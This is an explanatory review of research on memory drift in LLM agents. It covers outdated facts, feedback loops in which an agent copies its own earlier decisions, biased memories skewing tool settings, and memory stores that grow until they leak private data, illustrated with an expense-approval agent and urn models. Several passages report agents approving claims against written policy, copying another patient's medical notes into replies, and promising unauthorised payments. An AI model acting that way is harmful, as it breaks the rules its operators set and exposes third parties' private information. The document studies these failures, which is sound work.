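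An agent without memory that has never heard of the bonus rule can still give the outdated answer, just by agreeing with what the user's question suggests. Fan and colleagues recognise that drift rates are misleadingly low for agents that seldom give a plausible answer, and they also report the number of plausible answers.

### Outdated answers with perfect retrieval

Agents that do have memory can also drift. With the full history in its prompt, including the current fact, the model still gave the outdated answer to 206 of 322 questions. That rate is higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers included most of the scenarios only after finding that a weaker model, given the whole transcript, usually gave the outdated answer.

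They also examined an existing test, LongMemEval, in a version that puts all the necessary evidence in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Judges from two model families agreed that it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts in 16 of those failures. Human annotators, who checked a small sample that included other tests, applied that label less often than the judges.

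Most of the 16 failures seem to involve incomplete facts. Ten came from questions that combined information from several sessions, and only two came from questions designed around an updated fact. In one case, a user asked how many fish tanks they had, including one set up for a friend's child. The model answered two instead of three. The user had mentioned the child's tank only once, in passing, but had talked at length about a newer tank.

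Letting the model reason at length before answering didn't clearly help. On 50 questions, accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, a difference that could easily be chance. So the expense agent may still approve the $170 room, even if it reasons at length first, when its prompt contains both the note raising the hotel limit to $180 and a later one restoring it to $150.

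## How does a stored record change later behaviour?

An agent can pick up wrong facts from outdated notes, and it can also pick up bad ways of deciding from records of earlier decisions, because language models tend to copy worked examples in their prompts. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. If the prompt shows four past claims with their decisions, the model will usually decide the fifth similarly. Developers rely on this when they give an agent memory, since an agent that copies its successes should improve.

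### The feedback loop

Suppose the expense agent has append-only memory and sees the five past claims most similar to the current one. Its newest record is the approval of claim 101, the $46 taxi ride after a late flight.

Claim 107 is a $52 taxi ride, also without a receipt, taken in the middle of the afternoon. The harness retrieves the record of claim 101 because the two claims look alike. The model reads that the agent approved a similar claim, and approves this one too. It then writes a new record: taxi, $52, no receipt, approved. The new record doesn't mention a late flight, because there wasn't one.

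When the next such claim arrives, the agent retrieves two approvals, one of them without any excuse. After a few more rounds, all five records in view may be approvals. The agent's older decisions to refer such claims to a manager are still in the store, but they no longer reach the prompt. The standing instructions are unchanged and still require a receipt. How far the loop runs depends on how strongly the model copies past decisions and how many approvals it sees. A simple mathematical model can make this relationship precise.

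When an agent records its decisions and later copies them, it creates a loop that can repeat careful decisions as well as mistakes. An agent that only looks things up in a company handbook has no such loop, because it never writes in the handbook.

### Similar tasks, similar answers

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this loop on three agents with long streams of tasks. EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, was given 2,392 questions. AgentDriver, which plans a car's path over the next few seconds, was given 2,000 traffic scenes. The third agent, which identifies cyberattacks from network data, was given 1,200 cases. Each agent began with 100 to 180 stored examples, and the harness retrieved one to four similar records for each task. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3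 showed the same trends on the driving task.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a revised version at the ACL conference in July. Ida (2026) reports its results in slides for a Japanese study group, *最先端NLP勉強会2026*. The revision adds a synthetic agent, RegAgent, which predicts the output of a hidden linear function from a list of numbers. Its errors can be measured exactly, so the researchers could control how much error entered the store.

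For every task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the new input was to the retrieved one and how similar the two outputs were. With EHRAgent, for example, they compared the questions by the distance between their text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and used a program that detects copied code to compare the answers. Average input similarity and average output similarity rose together as the agents added records. The researchers call this the experience-following property.

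The correlation alone doesn't prove copying. Similar tasks usually have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would show some of the same pattern. A better test is to change only the answers in the records, which Xiong and colleagues also did.

### How errors spread

Xiong and colleagues gave AgentDriver a second version of its memory, in which the harness retrieved the same past scenes but the records held the path the human driver had taken instead of the agent's own answers. The agent with human answers did better from the start, so the content of the records mattered. When the agent stored everything it did, the gap also widened as the run went on. A feedback loop would produce this widening, because the agent copies an error into a new record and later copies that record. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

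In another test, the researchers added random noise to the initial records and didn't let the agent add new ones. Success still dropped quickly within the first 500 tasks. Errors can't build up in a store that never changes, so the agent was probably copying the bad records directly.

The researchers then compared rules for what to store. The fixed store keeps only its initial records. Three rules use an LLM judge to decide whether the agent's work is good enough to keep: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, and a GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuned on 300 labelled examples. The strict rule checks each answer against the correct one, standing in for a human reviewer. For RegAgent, the four filters instead limit the size of the error to 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0. The table gives success rates in per cent from the revised version, as Ida reports them.

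| Agent | Fixed store | Add everything | GPT-4o-mini judge | GPT-4.1-mini judge | Fine-tuned judge | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegAgent | 67.5 | 55.5 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 71.0 |
| EHRAgent | 16.8 | 13.1 | 26.2 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 38.5 |
| AgentDriver | 40.1 | 32.3 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 51.0 |
| Attack detector | 71.5 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 68.8 | 79.5 | 85.4 |

Every agent performed worst when it stored everything, worse even than when it learned nothing. All the versions faced the same kind of work, so harder tasks can't explain the difference.

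The experiments suggest that errors in a store do the harm, rather than its size. On the driving task, Xiong and colleagues also put human answers into the memories of the agent that added everything and the agent with a basic LLM judge. The two then performed about equally well, although one store was nearly twice the size of the other. RegAgent's results also fit this explanation. Its success rate rose from 63.2% to 71.0% as the researchers tightened the limit on error, and it beat the fixed store only at the tightest limit.

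The strict rule needs the correct answer to every task, but a company that had a manager check every expense claim would have little use for the agent. The fine-tuned judge is more realistic, and on the three practical agents it achieved between 58% and 82% of the strict rule's gain over the fixed store. Someone still has to label 300 examples for each kind of work, which Ida suspects may be costly when the right answer is hard to define. The size of the benefit also depends on the set-up. In the 2025 version, the strict rule improved the attack detector by only 3 points over the fixed store, compared with 14 in the revision.

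A weak judge may even strengthen the loop. Ida notes that input and output similarity correlated more strongly when an LLM judged the records, and suggests that the judge passes the kind of answers it favours, the agent copies them, and the judge then passes the copies. This is only a guess, but it would matter for the expense agent if the same model both approved claims and decided which approvals to store.

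However, after about 2,000 driving tasks, the agent with the strict rule overtook the version with human answers in its memory. Ida's explanation is that the human's path isn't always the best one, so a good selection of the agent's own paths can be better to copy. RegAgent, whose correct answers are exact, never overtook its error-free version.

### When a correct record misleads

Checking records before storing them doesn't prevent every error, because even an accurate record can lead the agent to a wrong decision later. Suppose the expense agent correctly refuses a $210 hotel bill for one night, since the limit is $150 a night. A later claim is also for $210 but covers two nights, so it is well within the limit. The harness retrieves the earlier refusal because the claims look nearly identical, and the agent would be wrong to copy it.

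Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. In 2025 they described it mainly as a failure of copying, where the retrieved task looks similar but the agent gives a different answer from the recorded one, so the record helps little. The revised definition also covers records that seem correct but mislead.

Such a record has nothing wrong with it when the agent writes it, so the researchers judge it by how later tasks that use it turn out. Their history-based deletion removes a record if the harness has retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it went badly on average. They compared this with periodic deletion, which removes records that the harness has rarely retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks, and with a combination that deletes a record for either reason. The table shows Ida's figures for agents that also used the strict rule when adding records.

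| Agent | No deletion | Periodic | History-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegAgent | 71.0 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 66.6 |
| EHRAgent | 38.7 | 38.6 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| AgentDriver | 51.0 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.0 |
| Attack detector | 85.4 | 80.8 | 89.6 | 85.5 |

History-based deletion improved the scores of EHRAgent and the attack detector by 3 to 4 points. AgentDriver's gain of less than a point could be due to chance, and RegAgent did slightly worse. The deleted records had produced much less similar answers than the ones kept, even when the inputs were about equally similar. That supports the researchers' explanation, though a rule that removes records with bad results would tend to remove such records anyway. Ida points out that better retrieval might also have avoided the problem, but nobody has tested that.

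The combined rule mainly saves space. In the 2025 version, it cut EHRAgent's store from 1,012 records to 248 and the attack detector's from 860 to 82, and no agent lost much more than a point of accuracy. Xiong and colleagues also tried a hard cap of 100 records on EHRAgent, removing the least useful record whenever the store was still over the limit. The agent kept most of its advantage over a fixed store of the same size. So a small store can work well if the method for choosing which records to keep is reliable.

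The tasks were then sorted into three groups and run one group after another, so the type of task changed abruptly twice. Performance generally stayed close to that on the unsorted tasks. On EHRAgent, the combined rule performed better than history-based deletion alone, perhaps because it also deletes records from the previous group once the harness stops retrieving them.

All this depends on how well the judge rates records. When a basic LLM judge controlled both adding and deleting, history-based deletion lowered the attack detector's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes discarded good records. Xiong and colleagues suggest using the results of later tasks as quality labels. This avoids extra labelling work only where the agent learns those results, and the expense agent rarely finds out whether an approval was right.

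### Memories with no bearing on the task

A record can affect a later task even if it describes something quite different. In the experiments by Dabas and colleagues, the memories were about the user's private life, and the tasks were professional ones in fields such as healthcare and finance. For example, an agent that remembers that a user likes to skim novels may choose the "quick" validation mode over the "comprehensive" one when merging a large product catalogue for that user.

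For each of the 105 scenarios, the researchers measured the share of important settings that moved from the value the model chose without memory to a worse one. For every model, this share was at least 0.38 with biased memories and at most 0.12 with neutral ones. The researchers supplied all the memories and never added the agent's choices to the store, so the test isolates a single step of the loop, in which the model reads a record and acts.

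These are worst-case figures, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised each one over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and the researchers kept the most successful attempt. Some of the effect came from shared wording, such as when a memory about "economy" travel came before a setting called "economy". When the researchers swapped in memories of the same trait from other scenarios, with no shared terms, 85% of the excess error remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

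To find out what happens inside a model, Dabas and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose internal calculations are open to inspection. They filled in each tool call up to the important setting, so that the model's next token would decide it. At that point they recorded the activations, the numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer. They did this once with an explicit instruction to be, say, impatient in all decisions, and once with the opposite instruction. The average difference gives a direction:

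v = mean activations when told to be impatient − mean activations when told the opposite

They then removed both instructions and measured how far memories alone moved the activations in that direction:

shift = (a(M) − a(∅)) · v / ‖v‖

where a(M) is the activation with memories in the prompt and a(∅) the activation without them. For all five traits in the study, biased memories moved the activations further along v than neutral ones did. An anecdote about skimming novels had, in part, the same internal effect as an order to hurry.

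The researchers also pushed the activations the other way, which restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 scenarios where biased memories had made the tool call wrong. They calculated the direction for each scenario from other scenarios with the same trait, so they hadn't fitted it to the answer they wanted. This is good evidence that the direction can control the setting, but weaker evidence that memory works mainly through it, because a push towards patience might correct a hasty choice whatever its cause.

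Biased memories also changed the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each part of the prompt when it computes the next token. More weight went to the memories and to formatting tokens, and less to the user's request and the tool description. Memories that shared words with the setting received the most weight. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the excess error rate from 0.331 to 0.237, so shared words explain some, but not most, of the drift.

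Dabas and colleagues then varied the share of biased memories from none to all. Even a small share could produce nearly the maximum drift. If the expense agent behaves the same way, a few lenient approvals among many strict decisions could change its behaviour, and halving the number of lenient records in its prompt might reduce the drift very little.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its error rate with biased memories from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its rate of 0.07 with neutral ones. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, where private life and work are easy to tell apart. In 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

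### Swapping memories between agents

If memory shapes behaviour, moving one agent's memory into another should move some of the behaviour too. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated society of fifty agents running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The agents chatted on three social platforms with no assigned goals. Each had a fixed persona description in its prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. In a separate run, the researchers added one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

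In a fixed-probe test, saved copies of the agents took a set of personality tests. The authoritarian agent scored far from all the others. On a scale where 0 is the average ordinary agent and 1 is the authoritarian agent at its most extreme, an ordinary agent with the authoritarian agent's memories scored 0.66, and an agent with the authoritarian persona and an ordinary agent's memories scored 0.64. Across twenty pairs, giving an ordinary agent either the authoritarian agent's persona or its memories moved it about 60% of the way along this scale, and the memories moved it slightly further.

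The two effects add up to more than 100%, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. They still qualify the finding about Paul, the personal agent that kept its character as long as its description was in every prompt. Here an ordinary agent also kept its own description, but someone else's memories still changed its answers considerably.

However, an authoritarian agent chose what to record in these memories and how to phrase it, so they may have worked much like a second persona description. A store of plain facts such as "taxi, $46, approved" would probably convey less of the agent's persona. Swapping memories is also a much more drastic change than ordinary drift, in which an agent gradually changes its memory through its own writing.

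Alisch and colleagues also restarted the simulation after two agents had exchanged their memories, and each behaved like the other from its next turn on. The agents also exchanged their current conversations, so the memories may not fully explain the change. All twenty pairs used the same authoritarian donor, simulated world and model.

### Restoring the instructions but keeping the memories

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original instructions is enough to fix it after it has become careless. The agent, running on gpt-4.1-mini, began with a self-description containing instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to give quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original self-description without clearing the memories.

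Another model scored the answers to five workplace dilemmas, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice, for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 with the edited description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. Tallam calculates the share of the change that survived:

H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

So about two-thirds of the change remained after the original description was restored. But the memories came from user messages that asked for the same style, one of which told the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. The agent may have been following its users' request, which would be learning rather than drift. The experiment didn't include an agent that received the same messages but kept the original description throughout, so it can't show whether the edit itself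 had any lasting effect.

In April 2026, Tallam ran a pilot with two small models from different companies, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The pilot covered ten security tasks with three runs of each, for a total of 240 responses. This time Tallam compared the responses by their embeddings instead of having a model judge them. The table shows the average distance between each response and the one that the same model gave with the original description and no memories.

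| Condition | gpt-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited description | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description, with memories | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, with memories | 0.149 | 0.145 |

Averaged over the tasks, 78% of the distance remained after restoration for gpt-4o-mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The pilot can't show that memory preserved the edited behaviour because, as Tallam acknowledges, no condition restored the description and also cleared the memories. Any extra text in the prompt might have shifted the answers as much.

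The choice of memories is an even bigger problem. They were 50 short technical questions and answers that the author had written in advance and used with every description. They couldn't contain habits the agent had picked up under the edited description, because the agent hadn't written them. The restored agent was the original agent with 50 unrelated questions and answers in its prompt.

Differences in response length also make the results harder to interpret. The average gpt-4o-mini response had 1,580 characters in the original condition, 318 with the edited description and memories, and 575 after the restoration. The short answers in the memories may have encouraged short responses. Tallam's second measure, the number of character changes needed to turn one response into another, is especially sensitive to length, so its higher ratios of 0.92 and 0.95 add little evidence. The pilot also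 compared each original response with itself, which always gives a distance of zero, so it provides no estimate of how much two responses to the same prompt would differ by chance.

Tallam plans a larger study of 2,700 responses, with one condition that clears the memories and another that replaces them with filler of the same length. To test for drift, the memories would also have to come from the agent's own work. Two copies of the expense agent could handle the same 100 claims, one under strict instructions and the other under lenient ones. A researcher could then give both copies the strict instructions, leave their memories in place, and see whether their decisions on the same test claims still differed.

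## What does a simple model predict for each policy?

We can use a small model of the expense agent's feedback loop to work out which differences between policies would follow from copying alone. The model is only an illustration and leaves out most of what real agents do.

Suppose that every claim is the same kind of borderline taxi ride. The agent approves each one with probability

(1 − e)x + e·p

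Here x is the share of approvals among the records in view, p is the rate at which the agent would approve with nothing to copy, and e is the weight it gives to that rate. The agent ignores its records when e = 1 and only copies them when e = 0. The examples mostly use p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, which describes an agent that mostly copies its records. If three of the five records in view are approvals, this agent approves with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62.

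A no-memory agent always approves with probability 0.8.

### Pure copying

When e = 0 and an append-only store starts with one approval and one refusal, the agent picks a stored record at random for each claim, repeats that record's decision and adds the result to the store. This process is called Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour.

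If the store starts with one approval and one refusal, adding an approval raises the chance of the next from 1/2 to 2/3. Each later record changes the chance less because the store is larger, so the share of approvals eventually settles. Pemantle explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007) that it settles at a random value. With this starting store, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the store instead starts with eight approvals and two refusals, the final shares average 0.8 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

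The order of the decisions doesn't affect their probability. Approving and then refusing has probability 1/2 × 1/3, and so does refusing and then approving. Each run therefore looks exactly like one from an agent that picked an approval rate at random on day 1 and then applied it without memory, so the effect of memory is visible only in the differences between runs.

A rolling window, by contrast, eventually fills by chance with records of one kind. The agent then has nothing else to copy, so every run ends in all approvals or all refusals. The time this takes is roughly proportional to k², where k is the window size, so it takes about six times as long with a window of 50 as with a window of 20.

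Newer records influence the outcome more because they stay in view longer. Suppose a window of five records holds four approvals and one refusal. If the refusal is the newest record, it will be in view for five more decisions, and the chance of ending in all refusals is 5/15. If it is the oldest, it will be in view for only one more decision, and the chance is 1/15.

### Append-only memory with some independent judgement

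Any value of e above 0 removes the random final share. With append-only memory, every run now heads towards p, but it may take a very long time to get there. After n records, the next one shrinks the expected gap between x and p by a factor of 1 − e/(n + 1). Multiplying these factors together makes the gap fade roughly as

n^(−e)

*Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2009) found the same law for an election in which some voters choose each candidate with probability equal to that candidate's share of the earlier votes, and others decide for themselves.

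With e = 0.1, the number of records must grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, to halve a bias. A bias present at record 10 therefore halves near record 10,000, which takes about 14 years at two claims a day.

Pemantle describes an urn that gains 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour after each draw. This urn also ends up half and half in the long run. But its e is about 0.002, so halving an early imbalance would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many balls, which shows that a long-run guarantee can be useless in practice.

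Differences between runs also persist. Hisakado and Mori found that if copying has more than half the weight, the standard deviation between runs shrinks as slowly as the bias. For the expense agent, starting from an empty store, the standard deviation of x is 0.29 at record 100 and still 0.18 at record 10,000. If independent judgement has more than half the weight, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would without copying.

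Limiting how many records the agent sees makes no difference in this model. If the harness shows five records picked at random from the store, the share of approvals among them equals, on average, the share in the whole store, so the chance of approval is the same as if the agent had read every record. This would not hold if the agent followed the majority instead of copying in proportion.

### A rolling window with some independent judgement

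A window of k records holds the same records as an append-only store until record k, so an experiment with fewer than k tasks can't show a difference between them. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) makes the same observation about an urn whose added balls expire. In its simulations, when each draw changed the urn only slightly, the results for every memory length stayed close to those for unlimited memory. Window size should therefore matter little for an agent that hardly copies from its records.

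For a heavy copier it matters a lot. After many claims, any two records in the window have the same correlation, ρ. A new record becomes correlated with those in view by copying them, which requires

ρ = (1 − e) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Solving this for ρ gives the variance of the share in view:

variance of x = p(1 − p) / (ke + 1 − e)

*Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2014) derives the full distribution of the number of approvals in the window, which is beta-binomial. With k = 5, the window holds only approvals about 67% of the time and only refusals about 9% of the time. The agent approves 98% of claims when the window holds only approvals and 8% when it holds only refusals, although its own judgement never changes.

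How quickly a bias fades also depends on k. The expected bias of each new decision is (1 − e) times the average bias in the window. If the bias shrinks by a factor λ with each record, then

1 = (1 − e)/k × (1/λ + 1/λ² + … + 1/λᵏ)

For k = 5, λ is 0.966, and the bias halves about every 20 records. The table gives results for p = 0.8 and e = 0.1.

| Window k | Standard deviation of x | Records for a bias to halve | Days, at two claims a day |
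|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 70 | 35 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 170 | 85 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 340 | 170 |

An agent with a short window recovers quickly from a bad start but keeps swinging between lenient and strict. Lengthening the window reduces the swings but makes early mistakes persist longer. For large windows, quadrupling the window size k halves the fluctuations and makes recovery take four times as long. A long window also delays wanted changes, because an agent whose own judgement has improved still sees its old decisions.

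The standard deviations for a window and an append-only store look similar but describe different kinds of variation. With a window of 50, each run keeps fluctuating around 80%, and two runs that differ today may have swapped places in a year. With 10,000 records in an append-only store, each run hardly changes, but some runs are lenient and others strict. A fixed-probe test on one run would make append-only memory look more stable, while a comparison between runs might not.

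Reducing the copying improves both sides of the trade-off. If e rises from 0.1 to 0.5 with a window of 50, the standard deviation falls from 0.16 to 0.08 and a bias halves in 28 records instead of 170. However, the agent also learns less from good records.

A harness can give independent judgement a fixed weight by keeping some examples permanently in view. *A Finite Memory Interacting Pólya Contagion Network and its Approximating Dynamical Systems* (2020) studies urns that lose each added ball after a set time but keep the original ones. Suppose the expense agent only copies, but the harness always shows it four example approvals and one example refusal alongside its last 45 decisions. The five examples make up a tenth of the view, so the agent behaves as if e were 0.1 and p were 0.8. In an append-only store, the same five examples would lose weight with every new record.

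The removal rule also affects how long a bias lasts. A capped store that removes a random record has the same spread as a rolling window of the same size, but a bias takes about twice as long to halve because some old records survive for a long time. At a cap of 50, halving takes around 350 records instead of 170.

A harness could also reduce the weight of old records gradually. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) model people whose past choices keep a fixed fraction γ of their weight each round, and they call 1/(1 − γ) the effective memory horizon. In the copying model, a horizon of 50 gives almost the same fluctuation and recovery time as a rolling window of 100, so reducing the weight gradually doesn't avoid the trade-off.

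### Expiry dates

Under a TTL policy, the store is a window whose size depends on traffic:

k ≈ claims per day × lifetime in days

With two claims a day and a 30-day lifetime, the store holds about 60 records. The table gives results for other rates, again with p = 0.8 and e = 0.1.

| Traffic | Records in store | Standard deviation of x | Time for a bias to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim every three days | 10 | 0.29 | 110 days |
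| Two claims a day | 60 | 0.15 | 100 days |
| Twenty claims a day | 600 | 0.05 | 100 days |

A TTL keeps the recovery time nearly constant in days, but the size of the fluctuations varies with traffic. With a rolling window, the fluctuations stay the same size and the recovery time depends on traffic. If the window is fixed at 60, a bias that takes 100 days to halve at two claims a day takes only 10 at twenty a day.

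The recovery time is over three times the lifetime of a record. Deleting a lenient decision after 30 days doesn't remove its influence, because the agent has already copied it and the copies expire later.

A 30-day break in traffic does erase the habit, because the agent then starts again from an empty store at its own rate of 80%. (Expiry also removes records that have become false, a benefit the model doesn't include.)

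### Two stable habits

So far the agent has copied in proportion to what it sees, so a view with 60% approvals pulls it towards 60%. Language models often follow a majority more strongly. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reported an S-shaped response in several models, with steeper curves in those that were more advanced at the time.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs". They showed a model a list of other agents' opinions and asked which one it supported. Its chance of choosing the first opinion approximately followed

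P(m) = ½ × (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

where m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 to 1 (or 2x − 1 in the notation used here). β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, a group can stay stuck on either opinion. That was the case for over 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

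These lists contained other agents' opinions, and the questions came with no rule to apply. An expense agent that reads its own decisions alongside a written policy may copy less.

Pemantle gives a simple example of an S-shaped response, in which the next draw follows the majority of three random draws from the urn. If the share of approvals is x, most of the three are approvals with probability 3x² − 2x³. With some independent judgement added, the expense agent approves with probability

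(1 − e)(3x² − 2x³) + e·p

With the same e and p as before, this agent has two stable approval rates, about 98% and about 11%, with a tipping point at 41%. At x = 0.5, it approves with probability 0.53, so the share tends to rise. At x = 0.3, the probability is 0.27, so the share tends to fall.

With append-only memory, each run locks into one of the two habits. A few refusals at the start could leave an agent approving 11% of claims indefinitely, even though it would approve 80% on its own judgement. With a rolling window, the agent occasionally switches habits, because a chance series of unusual decisions can fill enough of the window to push it past the tipping point. Hisakado and Mori estimate that the time between switches grows exponentially with window size.

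They also simulated an election in which half the voters follow the majority of the last r votes and the other half choose independently, picking the right candidate 60% of the time. At best, an average of 80% of votes go to the right candidate. With r = 5, the average levelled off near 65% after about 200 votes because the majority kept switching sides. With r = 51, it reached about 80%, but only after 100,000 votes. With unlimited memory, it stayed near 60% because the majority got stuck on the wrong candidate in some runs.

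A slowly growing window did better. Hisakado and Mori set r to three times the logarithm of the number of votes so far, so r is only about 40 after a million votes. The average rose smoothly to 80% and was higher than with the fixed window of 51 until about 100,000 votes. The window was short enough early on for runs to escape from the wrong side, and later grew long enough to keep them on the right side.

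A temporary influence can also leave a permanent habit. De Marzo and colleagues temporarily added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents. On one question, the group adopted the added agents' opinion and kept it after they were removed. An expense agent given unusually strict instructions for a month could likewise keep refusing claims long after finance withdrew those instructions, if its response to its own records is steep enough.

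The effect of compaction depends on how the summary describes the past. A summary that reads "40 approvals, 10 refusals" preserves the share of approvals, so it should have a similar effect to append-only memory. If the summary reads "usually approve", it leaves out the refusals, and the rewriting itself could push the agent towards one extreme.

### What real agents add

The predictions depend heavily on e, which researchers have rarely measured. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring it in an agent that writes database queries. The agent kept every attempt, up to 1,534, with its own judgement of whether the attempt was correct. For each new question, it saw the four most similar attempts.

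Its error rate was 32% when none of the four was a wrong answer it had marked as correct, and 61% when all four were. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.38. If copying explains the whole slope, e is about 0.62, and a bias at record 10 of an append-only store would halve by about record 31 instead of near record 10,000.

Copying may not explain the whole slope. Hard questions could have similar hard questions as neighbours, and the agent would then fail on both without copying. The slope stayed positive within each of three difficulty levels, which is evidence against this. But the slope rose to 0.44 when Asadolahi and colleagues counted the eight nearest attempts instead of four. The agent never saw the additional four, so they can't have influenced it, and some of the slope may reflect difficult topics.

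Another model of the loop includes the agent's grading of its own work, which the copying model leaves out. The agent marked 90% of its right answers correct, but also 76% of its wrong ones. The model predicted that the share of wrong answers among those marked correct would eventually be 45%, and the observed share was 42%. Without feedback, the model predicted 28%. This is weaker support for the loop than it seems, because the model's inputs came from the same run as the result. If difficult topics had produced the slope, the numbers would match just as well.

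The strength of copying can also change with the length of the view. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports that GPT-4o became worse at detecting a slight majority as a list of opinions grew, while a strong majority remained clear at every length. Giving GPT-4o the exact count removed the decline. A longer window might therefore weaken copying in a real agent, whereas in the simple model e is the same at every k.

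Du points out that well-designed memory systems also merge duplicates and resolve contradictions. If the harness merges ten nearly identical approvals into one record, that record may carry no more weight than a single refusal.

Real claims also differ, and a harness that retrieves similar records effectively divides the store into many smaller ones. An agent that has handled 300 taxi claims may have handled only three for damaged luggage. Its early luggage decisions could then keep shaping how it treats luggage claims long after its taxi decisions have settled.

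## What happens when an agent keeps everything?

In the copying model, every record concerns the same kind of decision, and the main danger of append-only memory is a habit that fades very slowly. A real store that keeps everything also contains outdated facts and details about other people. This can cause what Al-Tawaha and colleagues call temporal memory contamination, in which the records an agent collects during ordinary work gradually make it less safe, even without an attack.

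One example is an LLM office assistant at a medical practice that stores notes on a diabetic patient's treatment and her family's heart problems. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication. The harness retrieves the first patient's notes because the two cases look alike, and the assistant copies details from those notes into its reply.

They divide such a failure into a precondition, a trigger and a violation. The precondition is that the harness can put something in the view that is relevant to a message but unsafe to use in the answer. The trigger is the message, and the violation occurs when the model uses the unsafe content. A growing store can make the precondition more common, so violations can rise even if the model is no more likely to use unsafe content when it is in view.

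### Forty probes, every 200 interactions

The run over one Enron mailbox couldn't establish this, because the no-memory agent also accumulated violations, though fewer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore switched to fixed probes. They saved a copy of each agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 messages.

They did this with Enron mailboxes and with two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each. One covered 13 overlapping patient stories at a medical practice, and the other students' requests to a university registrar over six semesters. People checked that none of the synthetic messages was an attack.

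The researchers tested eight memory designs and used a judge model to decide which answers were unsafe. They again attributed a violation to memory only if the same model avoided it without memory, and they also required the unsafe content to match something in the retrieved records.

| Design | What it keeps | What reaches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full Memory | Every record | Every record, in the order stored |
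| Long-Term Memory | Every record | The records most similar to the message |
| Generative Agents | Every record, plus a model's reflections on them | Records ranked by age, importance and similarity |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Every record, each with a summary | Similar records, often as summaries |
| MemTree | A tree in which summaries partly replace records | Similar branches, almost regardless of age |
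| MemGPT | A short queue, an archive and a running summary | A mixture of these |
| MemoryBank | Summaries of past periods instead of records | Similar summaries |
| Short-Term Memory | The most recent records | All of them |

On the synthetic streams, the rate of violations caused by memory rose to about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search widely, such as Long-Term Memory, Generative Agents, Self-Controlled Memory and MemTree. It stayed roughly flat for Short-Term Memory, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on Enron were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but the trend and the order of the designs were similar.

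One of the registrar's errors came from an old record. A student asked whether a mathematics course in spring 2024 would let her graduate that May. The agent told her she would still need 29 credits after that spring, a figure it had copied from an audit made a year earlier.

Not all the designs with the largest increases keep everything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues include MemTree among them, although it partly replaces old records with summaries. They think much of the difference between designs comes from how widely each one searches its memory, because a wide search can retrieve a record of any age from an incompatible case. They also blame summaries. In one case, an agent summarised severance offers of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees as a range, then promised a third employee £20,000. The evidence on summaries is weaker, because Long-Term Memory returns none and its rate still rose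 steeply.

The rise could also have come from the order of the work. To test this, the researchers shuffled the streams, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then one interaction at a time. The upward trend mostly remained after both shuffles. MemTree's rate fell substantially after the full shuffle, probably because the shape of its tree depends on which records arrive together. Order was therefore not the main cause, but shuffling can't separate the effect of the number of records from that of their variety, because a longer stretch of work also brings in more people and more facts that later change.

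### How large is the effect?

Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose probes that had already led at least one design to a violation in a pilot run, so the high rates don't mean that 40% of ordinary emails would go wrong. A randomly chosen set of messages showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

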